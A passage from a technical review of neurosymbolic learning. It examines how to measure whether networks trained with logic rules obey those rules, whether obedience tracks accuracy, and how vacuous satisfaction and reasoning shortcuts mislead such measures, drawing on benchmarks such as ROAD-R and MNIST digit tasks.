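In a third test, the developer edits the stripes out of a tiger photograph and checks whether the "striped" and "tiger" scores both fall. Changing the background, which the rule doesn't mention, should leave both scores unchanged. Even if both fall after the stripes are removed, the stripes may have affected "tiger" without going through the "striped" concept. Repeating the test with the "striped" score held at its original value can reveal this, because any remaining fall in "tiger" must come from elsewhere.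 Passing the test on a few photographs doesn't establish that the network has learned the intended concept.

Researchers often measure agreement instead because it is easier. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) extracts logic rules from a trained network and reports their fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules and the network give the same answer. On two small benchmarks, its rules agreed with the network 90.3 and 92.7 per cent of the time. On the second benchmark, two competing methods both reached 94.7 per cent, one with an average of 48 clauses and the other with 6. Rule sets that different probably don't both describe how the network reaches its answers, and their fidelity scores don't show which, if either, does. Agreement would be even less informative for NSF-SRL, because the system selects rules that match the label.

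### Whether people can use the rules

A faithful rule may still not help the people who read it. Researchers can test this by asking people to predict what the model will do in a new case, or to find and correct its mistakes, and comparing their results with and without the rule.

Al Farabi and colleagues showed about 60 students explanations of two Markov logic classifiers for Yelp reviews, one for spam and one for sentiment. Half of the survey versions used the researchers' ranked rules, and the other half used LIME, a standard tool that explains a prediction by approximating the classifier with a simpler model. The students rated the ranked rules higher. One question asked the students whether they could predict spam or sentiment in new reviews, but the researchers did not test whether they could.

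In *On Explaining Visual Captioning with Hybrid Markov Logic Networks*, Shah, Sarkhel and Venugopal (2025) ran a larger study with 1,000 crowd workers and 25 technical users. Their system uses weighted rules to choose three training images that might explain how a separate model learned to write a caption. Crowd workers rated how well the explanations matched their own interpretation of how the system learns, with average scores of 3.9 to 4.1 out of 5. A plausible but wrong explanation could therefore score well. Agreement between raters was also low, at 0.19 to 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

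Neither study measured whether the weighted rules helped people predict or correct the model. Studies of other kinds of explanation have measured prediction, and their results are a reason not to rely on ratings. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted a language model's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing the model's own explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

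Explanations can help much more than this. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants predicted an agent's next action significantly better with the researchers' explanations than with none, and about as well as with explanations by human experts.

The accuracy of the explanations also seems to matter. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants received explanations of a model whose decision rule the researchers knew. Fourteen participants could state the rule when the explanations were 100 per cent correct and 17 could at 85 per cent, but only 4 could at 70 per cent and 2 at 55 per cent. Some participants predicted the model well without being able to state its rule, so a test of weighted rules should measure both abilities.

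Such a test could show people a photograph with its label and rule, then ask what label the system would give if "striped" dropped to 0. For a familiar class in NSF-SRL, a participant who trusted the tiger rule would wrongly expect the label to change.

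## Measuring whether predictions obey the rules, and whether obedience goes with accuracy

Counting broken rules needs no labelled data. A program turns the network's scores into true-or-false predictions and checks them against each rule. Obedience is therefore easy to report, but calling it a sign of accuracy could mean any of three things: that models which obey the rules more often are also more accurate, that training a network on the rules makes it more accurate, or that a prediction which breaks a rule is probably wrong. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the case is strongest for the third.

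### Four measures and a threshold

Researchers commonly report one or more of these measures:

- the share of predictions that break at least one rule (the rule satisfaction rate is 1 minus this share)
- the average number of violations per prediction
- the share of rules that at least one prediction breaks
- the mean truth degree, averaged over all rules and predictions

They can disagree even on a tiny example. Suppose a network gives four boxes in a street scene these scores:

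| | Car | Traffic light | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Box 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Box 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Box 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

There are three rules: nothing is both red and green, nothing is both a car and a traffic light, and every box contains one or the other. A label counts as predicted if its score is above the threshold:

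| Threshold | Predictions that break a rule | Violations per prediction | Rules broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 1.0 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.25 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 1.0 | 33% |

At a threshold of 0.25, box 3 gets all four labels and breaks two rules. At 0.75, boxes 3 and 4 get no labels, which breaks the rule that every box contains a car or a traffic light. Thresholds of 0.25 and 0.95 give the same number of violations per prediction, but a larger share of predictions break a rule at 0.95, and a larger share of the rules are broken at 0.25.

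The mean truth degree does not depend on the threshold. It is 0.82 in product logic and 0.97 in Łukasiewicz logic, whether the threshold leads 25 or 100 per cent of the final predictions to break a rule.

A satisfaction rate also depends on how many predictions each rule connects. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) tests a classifier that reads 97.6 per cent of handwritten digits correctly. Its readings were consistent with the rules of addition in 93 per cent of sums of two one-digit numbers, but in only 75 per cent of sums of two four-digit numbers. The readings obeyed the rules of sudoku in 70 per cent of puzzles with 30 handwritten clues. Satisfaction rates measured on different sets of rules are therefore a poor guide to which network is better.

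### ROAD-R's violation rates

In 2022, *ROAD-R* measured rule violations by six video models that were then state of the art. The models shared a detection framework but combined information from successive frames differently. Across thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of predictions that broke a rule was lowest at 0.1, where it was above 90 per cent, and reached 99 per cent at 0.9.

It may seem odd that a higher threshold doesn't help, since a network that predicts fewer labels has fewer chances to contradict itself. Most of the rules do forbid pairs of labels, but a prediction with no labels breaks the two that require an agent and a location. The extremes show how far this can distort the measures:

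| Threshold | Labels predicted | Predictions that break a rule | Violations per prediction | Rules broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All 41 | 100% | 214 | 88% |
| 1 | None | 100% | 2 | 0.8% |

Most predictions broke roughly two rules, as largely empty predictions would. The 90 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that nine in ten road users received contradictory labels, though some did. All six models labelled some traffic lights both red and green.

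A later result on the same data looks much better. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* reports that a different object detector, DETR, broke no rules in 27.5 per cent of video frames. This measure is stricter than counting boxes, because a frame fails if any of its boxes breaks a rule. The dataset has about 4.6 annotated boxes per frame, so if the detector predicts a similar number and boxes break rules independently, about 75 per cent of its boxes obeyed every rule. The detectors differ, but some of the gap from the 2022 figures may come from differences in which boxes each team counted.

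### What a violation proves

If every correct answer obeys a rule, a prediction that breaks it must have at least one wrong label among those in the rule. A prediction that breaks two rules with no labels in common must have at least two errors. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) shows a model that labelled a traffic light "red" in one frame and both "red" and "green" in the next. A light can't be both, so the second prediction is certainly wrong. A program can detect this without knowing the light's real colour, but it can't tell from the rule which label to remove.

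The share of completely correct predictions therefore can't exceed the share that obey every rule. RCGRU, the most accurate of the six models in *ROAD-R*, broke a rule in at least 92 per cent of its predictions, so at most 8 per cent could have had all 41 labels right.

Obeying the rules does not show that a prediction is correct. A network that calls every red light green still obeys the rule about colours. If the digit classifier's errors are independent, it reads all 30 clues correctly in about 48 per cent of sudoku puzzles, yet its readings obeyed the rules in 70 per cent. In that case, many puzzles must have contained misread digits that did not break the rules. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) describes a layer that forces every output to obey the rules. A network with this layer solved 66 per cent of sudoku boards correctly, so about a third of its boards obeyed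 the rules but were wrong.

Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, generated artificial tasks in which every true output satisfies the rules, so every violation is an error. In one setting, an ordinary network got the whole output right in 66.4 per cent of cases and broke the rules in 12.4 per cent, so violations accounted for 37 per cent of its wrong outputs. In a harder setting, with 58.2 per cent of outputs right and 17.3 per cent in violation, they accounted for 41 per cent. Checking for violations is therefore a useful way to find errors in these tasks, but the absence of a violation is weak evidence that an output is correct.

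The same method can check human labels. *ROAD-Waymo* (2024), a larger successor to *ROAD-R* filmed in American cities, checked its annotations against 251 rules and sent every violation back to the annotators. After four rounds, no violations remained, and the annotators had corrected the labels of 6,276 tubes (sequences of boxes that follow one object through a video). The rules included one that *ROAD-R* had dropped because incorrect labels broke it, which was that nothing can move towards the camera car and away from it at once. The check can't find mistakes that break no rule, such as a van labelled "car" throughout.

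A violation of a soft rule suggests an error but doesn't prove one, and it can become a less reliable sign of error as the network improves. Take the invented collection of 192 tigers and 8 ginger tabbies, all catlike, tawny and striped. Suppose a network detects these properties perfectly and never calls a tabby a tiger, but misses 24 of the tigers. It breaks the tiger rule 32 times, on the 24 missed tigers and on the 8 tabbies it described correctly. So 75 per cent of the violations are errors. A better network that misses only 2 tigers breaks the rule 10 times, and only 20 per cent of those violations are errors.

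### Whether more obedient models are more accurate

On *ROAD-R*, more accurate models did not always break fewer rules. RCGRU scored 30.78 out of 100 for accuracy and another model, C2D, scored 27.57, yet RCGRU broke more rules. The researchers measured accuracy by frame mean average precision, which scores how well a model ranks correct boxes above incorrect ones for each label and averages the results. To count as correct, a box must overlap the annotated one by at least half of their combined area. Accuracy and rule-breaking can diverge because average precision is calculated separately for each label from the ranking of its scores, while a violation depends on which labels pass the threshold together.

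Giunchiglia and colleagues found a similar mismatch in medicine. They trained four kinds of model to predict a patient's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. The risk can't fall as the period gets longer. Logistic regression and random forests gave predictions that broke this rule for about 20 per cent of patients, compared with over 99 per cent for neural networks and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Random forests had the fewest violations and the lowest accuracy at five years.

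This measure counts any fall in predicted risk, however small, so it may exaggerate the practical difference between the models. For numerical outputs, it also helps to measure the distance to the nearest permitted output. The average distance can rise even as a network's average error falls, as happened when Buleshnyi and colleagues added rules to tasks with numerical outputs.

Obedience and accuracy did rise together in *Extending Answer Set Programs with Neural Networks* (2020), which trained the same network to find shortest paths under different sets of rules:

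| Rules used in training | Outputs that obey the path rule | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3% | 22.4% |
| One | 96.6% | 28.9% |
| Three | 100% | 40.1% |
| Four | 30.1% | 22.7% |

The order is the same in both columns, but the sizes of the changes differ greatly. Going from no rules to one raised obedience by 68 points and accuracy by 6.5. Going from one rule to three raised obedience by 3.4 points and accuracy by 11.2. Adding a fourth rule erased nearly all of the gains in both.

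These cases don't support ranking models by how often they obey the rules. A very low satisfaction rate limits the share of completely correct answers, but otherwise the model that obeys the rules more often can easily be the less accurate one.

### Whether training on the rules raises accuracy

The best result in *ROAD-R* combined a loss based on Łukasiewicz logic with output repair, which changes labels after prediction until no rule is broken. Testing each part separately shows what it contributed:

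| Version of RCGRU | Mean average precision | Predictions that break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.78 | At least 92% |
| With rule loss | 31.78 | No significant reduction |
| With output repair | 30.78 | 0% |
| With both | 31.81 | 0% |

The combined model improves on both accuracy and obedience, but its obedience can't explain its higher accuracy. Almost all of the accuracy gain came from the rule loss, which barely changed the violations, while the repair produced all of the gain in obedience and had little effect on accuracy.

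The one-point gain is also uncertain. The researchers reported the best of three weights for the rule loss and the best of nine thresholds for the repair. The Łukasiewicz loss lowered the score of another model, SlowFast, from 28.79 to 28.47, and a loss based on Gödel logic lowered RCGRU's score to 29.57.

A later study on the same data suggests that rules help more when labels are scarce. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, trained RCGRU on different shares of the labelled data and measured the same average precision:

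| Labelled data used | No rules | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.49 | 26.34 | 26.24 | 24.53 |
| 20% | 26.81 | 30.76 | 29.13 | 26.96 |
| 50% | 31.56 | 32.71 | 34.07 | 31.66 |
| 75% | 33.57 | 34.39 | 33.89 | 34.06 |
| 100% | 33.39 | 32.16 | 34.42 | 33.34 |

The largest gain from the rules was 3.95 points, with 20 per cent of the labels. With all the labels, only Łukasiewicz logic helped. Without rules, going from 75 to 100 per cent of the labels slightly lowered the score, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. Product logic, which did best when networks had to learn their concepts through the rules, made almost no difference here. The study reports no violation rates, so it is evidence only about accuracy.

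On *ROAD-Waymo*, rule losses again had small and mixed effects. Gödel logic raised the test score for locations from 15.72 to 16.89 but lowered the score for actions from 16.00 to 15.66. Training took about 2.75 times as long.

Studies that report both accuracy and obedience often find that the same change affects them differently. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) found that training with any of the logics it tested made image classifiers satisfy their constraints significantly more often, but always made them slightly less accurate. Changing the weight of the rule loss affected both irregularly, so results from a few weights are a poor guide to results from others. With DETR on *ROAD-R*, enforcing the rules as hard constraints at prediction time raised the share of frames without violations from 27.5 to 100 per cent and left the F1 score almost unchanged, at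 0.461 compared with 0.457, in a single run.

Buleshnyi and colleagues compared three ways of improving an ordinary network on their artificial tasks. One uses a solver to replace each output with the nearest one that obeys the rules. CCN+, a layer that takes part in training, corrects outputs by a quicker approximate method. The last is a sequential model, which predicts the labels one at a time, taking earlier ones into account, and never sees the rules. These are the results for tasks with two and four rules per label:

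| Method | Accuracy change, two rules per label | Violations | Accuracy change, four rules per label | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | – | 10.5% | – | 4.0% |
| CCN+ | +1.0 | 0% | −1.6 | 0% |
| Solver | +3.9 | 0% | +1.6 | 0% |
| Sequential model | +7.5 | 1.1% | +3.1 | 0.0% |

With four rules per label, all three methods eliminated violations, but their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.1. The loss is not much larger than its standard error of 1.3. With two rules per label, only the most accurate method still produced violations. The sequential model learned to satisfy the rules from examples alone, so a high satisfaction rate isn't evidence that a developer gave the network any rules. The solver's advantage shrank with more training data, from 6.1 points with 400 examples to 1.7 with 16,000.

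Rules can seriously harm a model when training gives them too much influence. In *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks*, De Santis, Park and Zanichelli (2026) used the first few recorded events in cases such as hospital treatments and loan applications to predict how each case would end. Their rules covered the order of events, the time between them, and details such as a patient's oxygen level. Some came from experts and others from the data.

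Their method has two stages. For the first five passes through the training data, the labels have a weight of 0.8 and the rules 0.2. The system then scores each rule on separate validation data:

rule score = mean truth degree × exp(−λ × variance of the truth degree)

λ is 1 or 2, so a rule that holds to very different degrees in different cases gets a lower score. The system discards rules below a cutoff and trains for 50 more passes with the rest. These are the F1 scores, in per cent, for one type of network:

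| Cases | Labels only | All rules, no weighting or pruning | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis treatment | 69.1 | 18.8 | 75.8 |
| Loan applications, 2012 | 53.2 | 45.0 | 57.3 |
| Loan applications, 2017 | 69.7 | 66.3 | 70.7 |
| Traffic fines | 67.3 | 46.4 | 68.2 |

The network trained with all the rules was right in only 21 per cent of the sepsis cases, although there were two possible outcomes. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to vacuous satisfaction, in which a network satisfies rules by not meeting their conditions. That is plausible, but they report no satisfaction rates, so it is unclear whether the failed network obeyed its rules or whether the two-stage network obeys them more often. The comparison also changes both the weighting and the pruning, so either could account for most of the recovery. The pruning formula doesn't guard against vacuous satisfaction, because a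 rule whose condition never holds has a truth degree of 1 in every case and gets the highest possible score.

The researchers also tested the networks on a set with extra cases that obeyed the rules. Such cases made up 4 per cent of the sepsis training data and 32 per cent of this test set. The two-stage network reached an F1 score of 90.0, compared with 73.3 for an ordinary network without rules. This is good evidence that rules can make up for a shortage of examples of the behaviour they describe. It is weaker evidence of general accuracy, because adding cases whose outcomes agree with the rules favours a network trained to follow them.

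## Detecting rules that are satisfied only because their conditions never hold

A rule whose condition never holds gets a perfect satisfaction rate. The reason is the truth table of "if A then B":

| A | B | "If A then B" |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | satisfied |
| true | false | broken |
| false | true | satisfied |
| false | false | satisfied |

In the last two rows, the rule holds because A is false, whatever the value of B. This is called vacuous satisfaction. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) credits the first formal definition of this problem to Beatty and Bryant, who called it "antecedent failure" in their 1994 work on checking system designs. For example, a design that can never receive a request satisfies the rule that every request must be granted.

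Vacuous satisfaction is usually correct. A zebra isn't catlike, so the tiger rule should hold vacuously for a photograph of one. Vacuous satisfaction is a fault only when the condition is true but the network predicts that it is false. A satisfaction rate counts both cases as successes.

### How training lowers the conditions

In product logic, training on the tiger rule raises "tiger" but also lowers the three conditions. For image 7, the slopes were 0.50 for "tiger" and −0.34, −0.38 and −0.43 for "catlike", "tawny" and "striped". If a small training step moves each score in proportion to its slope, the gain from each score is proportional to the square of its slope. Raising "tiger" then accounts for only 36 per cent of the improvement, and the rest comes from lowering the three conditions.

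Suppose that training continues until the rule is fully true, with no other loss and with the four scores free to move. The result depends on the starting score for "tiger":

| | Catlike | Tawny | Striped | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 7 at the start | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| After training | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Same image with a lower "tiger" score | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
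| After training | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.43 |

In the first case, the network ends up predicting a tiger without stripes. In the second, it satisfies the rule perfectly by no longer predicting stripes, and still doesn't predict a tiger. Semantic loss produces the same end points because, for this rule, it is the negative logarithm of the same truth degree.

Uncertain predictions don't fully satisfy the rule either. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) illustrates this with the rule that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. If the two scores are independent, the rule holds with probability 1 − red × green, which reaches 1 only if one of the scores is 0. Training on this rule alone therefore pushes one of the scores towards 0, even when there is no evidence about which colour is off.

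### When lowering a condition is correct

"If A, then B" is equivalent to its contrapositive, "if not B, then not A". Under the tiger rule, an animal in a photograph labelled "lion" can't be catlike, tawny and striped, so training should lower at least one of those three scores. But if the "tiger" score is low only because the network has never been trained on a labelled tiger, the same change satisfies the rule merely by making its condition false.

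*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) lists four possible explanations when a system that knows "all ravens are black" appears to observe a raven that isn't black. They carry over to an image that the network scores as catlike, tawny and striped but not a tiger:

- The conditions are right and the conclusion is wrong, so the animal is a tiger.
- The conclusion is right and a condition is wrong, as with a lion in striped shadow.
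- Both are wrong, as with a white tiger that looks tawny in evening light.
- Both are right and the animal is an exception, such as a ginger tabby.

The rule's gradient is identical in all four cases. Only other evidence, such as labels, can separate them.

Most images in a collection don't meet a given rule's condition, so lowering the condition's predicted value is correct for most of them. But the network uses the same parameters for every image, so this can also lower the value for images that do meet the condition. He, Dai and Li (2022) demonstrate this in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, using artificial data in which every blue item is a circle and every item of another colour has another shape. The training data labelled only the shapes, and the single rule was "if blue, then circle". The network predicted colour correctly at first, but after training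 it never predicted blue.

This can happen because the product formula's slope for "blue" is −(1 − circle). A red triangle therefore pushes the "blue" score down at nearly full strength, even if that score is already close to 0. A blue circle that the network recognises as a circle gives a slope near 0, so it does nothing to keep the score up. He et al. call this tendency implication bias and show that the Łukasiewicz formula and the Gödel formula max(1 − a, b) also have it.

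### Learning a digit from a rule

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, designed a test to reveal when a network satisfies a rule only because the rule's condition never holds. They removed the labels of all sixes from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and instead supplied the rule that if an image rotated by 180 degrees is a 9, the original is a 6. The network still had labels for nines, so it could learn to recognise a rotated six as a nine and use the rule to work out the missing label.

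Takemura and Inoue ran this test on a wider range of systems in 2026. Each of their 10,000 training examples contained a labelled image of another digit, an unlabelled six and the same six rotated. They trained each system for five passes through the data and averaged ten runs. The systems included DeepProbLog, which computes probabilities from logic programs, and NeurASP, which uses a solver to compute its gradients. Their own matrix method stores the rules as a table of numbers with a separate entry for each atom. These are the results, in per cent, with the first two columns measured on test images of sixes:

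| System | Rotated six not classified as 9 | Six recognised | Accuracy on all digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without the rule | 33.0 | 0.0 | 88.4 |
| Semantic loss | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.1 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 99.6 | 7.8 | 60.5 |
| NeurASP | 98.8 | 0.0 | 87.6 |
| Li, Liu and colleagues' method | 96.9 | 0.0 | 83.5 |
| DeepProbLog | 93.7 | 0.0 | 87.2 |
| Matrix method | 77.7 | 92.3 | 96.7 |
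| DeepStochLog | 35.0 | 97.7 | 97.0 |

The rule holds for a six if the network avoids the 9 or recognises the 6, so its satisfaction rate is at least the larger of the first two figures. DeepStochLog therefore satisfies the rule on at least 97.7 per cent of sixes and recognises 97.7 per cent of them, while semantic loss satisfies it on 100 per cent and recognises none. The satisfaction rate can't distinguish the system that learned the digit best from one that didn't learn it at all.

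The rule itself did damage. The network trained without it classified 67 per cent of rotated sixes as nines, as the rule's condition requires, but applying the rule through semantic loss reduced this to zero. Overall accuracy also fell by 12 points, and since neither network recognised any sixes, the whole drop came from labelled digits.

Takemura and Inoue also reversed the test by hiding the labels of nines, and measured both versions on USPS, a second collection of handwritten digits. The percentages of hidden digits recognised were:

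| System | Sixes, MNIST | Sixes, USPS | Nines, MNIST | Nines, USPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStochLog | 97.7 | 56.6 | 96.2 | 10.7 |
| Matrix method | 92.3 | 42.4 | 65.6 | 19.4 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 7.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Each of the other four systems | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The same two systems succeeded each time, but much less well on USPS. The results for nines also show that the first column of the earlier table is not enough to identify an escape. DeepStochLog classified only 1 per cent of rotated MNIST nines as sixes, so the condition almost never held, yet it recognised 96.2 per cent of the nines. DeepProbLog classified 69 per cent of them as sixes and recognised no nines, so it broke the rule. On USPS, even the network without the rule gave 92.3 per cent of rotated sixes a label other than 9, so a high figure there can reflect poor recognition of the rotated digit.

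Takemura and Inoue attribute their method's success partly to using a separate entry for each atom, which they contrast with systems that can satisfy a rule through partial truth values. They acknowledge that this can't be the full explanation, since NeurASP also represents atoms separately and failed, while DeepStochLog succeeded with a different approach.

The gradients may account for some of the difference. Let p be the score for "the rotated image is a 9" and q the score for "the image is a 6". In product logic, the violation is p × (1 − q). With no labels for sixes, q starts near 0, so training lowers p at nearly full strength but raises q only in proportion to p, and the gradient that raises q vanishes as p falls to 0. The matrix method uses Łukasiewicz arithmetic, where the violation is max(0, p − q), so it raises q as strongly as it lowers p until the two are equal.

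The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Takemura and Inoue wrote the rule in each system's language, and the versions differ. The DeepStochLog version maps a rotated 9 to a 6 and every other rotated digit to itself, which is more than the original rule states. Second, every unlabelled image showed the hidden digit. A realistic unlabelled collection would contain all ten digits, and the rule should hold vacuously for most of them.

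### Two remedies

Li, Liu and colleagues argue that existing losses fail because they don't consider how a rule is satisfied. Their method rewrites the digit rule as "the rotated image is not a 9, or the image is a 6", and measures how far each part is from being true:

cost = τ × shortfall of the first part + (1 − τ) × shortfall of the second part

Training adjusts τ, a number between 0 and 1, along with the network. The method also sets the rule's strength automatically, increasing it as the average violation shrinks.

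In their own experiment, the network trained this way recognised 97.7 per cent of sixes and satisfied the rule in 98.9 per cent of cases, whereas the one trained with semantic loss satisfied it in 97.0 per cent and recognised no sixes. But in Takemura and Inoue's tests, which used code based on the original, the network trained with the same method recognised no sixes or nines. The original experiment trained for 60 passes through the data rather than five, which might explain the difference, but neither paper tests this.

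Li, Liu and colleagues prove that once τ has settled, the loss equals the smaller of the two shortfalls. The method therefore improves whichever part of the rule is easier to satisfy, which need not be the conclusion. In their experiment, the labelled nines probably made it hard for the network to stop predicting 9, so recognising the six was easier.

He and colleagues instead reduce the influence of images with a low rule loss, most of which don't meet the rule's condition. One version ignores every image whose loss is below a threshold. They tested it on addition equations in which small photographs of ten kinds of object stood for the digits, with one labelled photograph of each kind. Accuracy was 19.0 per cent with the ordinary product loss, 67.9 with semantic loss and 85.8 with the threshold. On a task with weaker rules, such as "a shark is a fish", and ten labelled images per class,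 accuracy was 45.6 per cent with the threshold and 45.2 for a network without rules.

This remedy works best if it starts early. Once the network gives an image of a real tiger a "striped" score near 0, the rule loss for that image is low, so the threshold excludes the image whose score most needs correcting.

### Checks on the condition and the conclusion

A developer can detect an escape by reporting three figures for each rule beside its satisfaction rate:

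1. How often the network predicts the condition, compared with how often it is true.
2. How often the rule holds among the cases where the network predicts the condition.
3. How accurate the conclusion is among the cases where the condition is true.

Three networks label the same invented collection of 10,000 photographs, in which 192 tigers and 8 ginger tabbies meet all three conditions. Network A never predicts "striped" or "tiger". Network B predicts the three conditions for only ten photographs, all of tigers, and labels only those ten as tigers. Network C detects the conditions perfectly, misses two tigers and labels no tabby as a tiger.

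| Network | Satisfaction, all photographs | Condition predicted (true in 200) | Satisfaction when condition is predicted | Tigers recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0 | undefined | 0 of 192 |
| B | 100% | 10 | 100% | 10 of 192 |
| C | 99.9% | 200 | 95% | 190 of 192 |

Network C is by far the best, but it has the lowest satisfaction rate on both measures. Restricting the rate to predicted conditions exposes network A but not network B. The other two figures expose network B. If the condition has several parts, the developer should also check each one separately, because a single missing concept makes the rule vacuous.

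Comparing predictions with the truth requires labels for the conditions, at least on a sample. A developer without labels can still compare the network with one trained without the rule. In the missing-digit test, the fall from 67 per cent to zero would have been a clear warning.

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, provide a realistic example. They trained a language model to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it, and added rules about groups of three sentences. They reported violations both as a share of all groups and as a share of those that met the condition. Dividing the first figure by the second shows how often the model predicted the condition:

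| Rule | Violations, all groups | Violations when condition is predicted | Condition predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| If 1 entails 2 and 2 contradicts 3, then 1 contradicts 3 | 1.8% → 0.2% | 49.6% → 46.5% | 3.6% → 0.4% |
| If 1 is neutral towards 2 and 2 entails 3, then 1 does not contradict 3 | 1.2% → 0.2% | 9.0% → 1.8% | 13% → 11% |

Training with the rules cut overall violations of both by more than four fifths. The second rule showed a real improvement, because the model predicted its condition almost as often as before and broke the rule much less often when it did. For the first rule, the model mostly stopped predicting the condition, and still broke the rule in nearly half of the cases where it did predict it.

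The additional "neutral" predictions may be correct, rather than just a way to satisfy the rules without meeting their conditions. The sentences were random captions on the same topic, most of which are probably neutral towards one another, and accuracy on labelled test sets didn't fall. But nobody labelled the groups, so we can't tell from the figures whether the model was right. Li, Gupta and colleagues warn that without any labels, these rules can push every prediction towards "neutral".

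For more complicated rules, it can be hard to tell which part is the condition. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) uses a more general check on systems that learn by trial and error. The check replaces the conclusion with "false" and tests whether the rule still holds. The tiger rule becomes "nothing is catlike, tawny and striped". If a prediction also satisfies this version, its value for "tiger" was not needed to satisfy the original rule.

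Retraining with a weaker rule and comparing the results is less reliable. Bacchiani proves that when training rewards only satisfying the rule, a solution that always satisfies the stronger rule is also optimal for the weaker one. The two trained systems may therefore differ only because training happened to reach different, equally good solutions.

Bacchiani also distinguishes vacuity that the environment forces from vacuity that the learner could have avoided. In one example, an agent has to cross a frozen lake, and if it steps on a certain square, it must later visit a reset square. Two routes reach the goal in eight moves, one through both squares and one that avoids the first. An agent on the second route satisfies the rule vacuously, even though the other route is just as short. For an image classifier, vacuity is forced when no test image truly meets the condition, as with the okapi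 rule in the invented collection. Even a correct network then satisfies the rule vacuously on every test image.

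## Testing whether the network's concepts mean what the rules say

A network can predict its rules' conditions as often as they occur, obey every rule and label every training example correctly, even though its concepts don't match their names. Researchers call such an unintended mapping from inputs to concepts a reasoning shortcut. The car whose "red light" output also responds to pedestrians has learned one. Satisfaction rates and label accuracy can't reveal a shortcut, but a developer can identify possible shortcuts by working out which mappings the rules allow, or compare the network's concepts with human labels on a sample of images.

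### Three ways to read five digits

A small task called MNIST-Half shows how shortcuts arise. The network receives pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and learns to recognise the digits with only their sum as a label. The training data contain only four sums: 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 2+3=5 and 2+4=6.

Let f(d) be the digit the network reports for images of d. The first sum forces f(0) = 0, and the second then forces f(1) = 1. The other two require f(3) = 5 − f(2) and f(4) = 6 − f(2). No answer can exceed 4, so f(2) can be 2, 3 or 4:

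| Image shows | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended mapping | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3-2-3 shortcut | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4-1-2 shortcut | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

All three mappings give the correct sum for every training pair, but they differ on new pairs such as 3+4, where the two shortcuts give 5 and 3 instead of 7. Adding the training sum 0+2=2 forces f(2) = 2 and leaves only the intended mapping. If the classifier can also output the digits 5 to 9, the number of mappings that fit the original four sums rises to six.

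### Accuracy on the digit sums

Takemura and Inoue trained several systems on these four sums, then added up to three more. The table gives the percentage of test digits each system recognised, averaged over ten runs:

| System | Four sums | Plus 0+2 | Plus 0+2, 0+3 | Plus 0+2, 0+4 | Plus all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP, digit pairs listed | 41.1 | 97.4 | 91.7 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| NeurASP, compact rules | 41.0 | 41.1 | 91.5 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
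| Matrix method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 99.5 |
| Semantic loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 23.2 | 27.1 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| DeepStochLog | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The MNIST test set contains 980 zeros, 1,135 ones, 1,032 twos, 1,010 threes and 982 fours, or 5,139 images of these five digits. Both shortcuts get only the zeros and ones right, so either would score 2,115/5,139, or 41.2 per cent, which matches the scores of 41 per cent. A single run with the intended mapping would have raised the average to about 47 per cent, so probably none of the ten runs found it.

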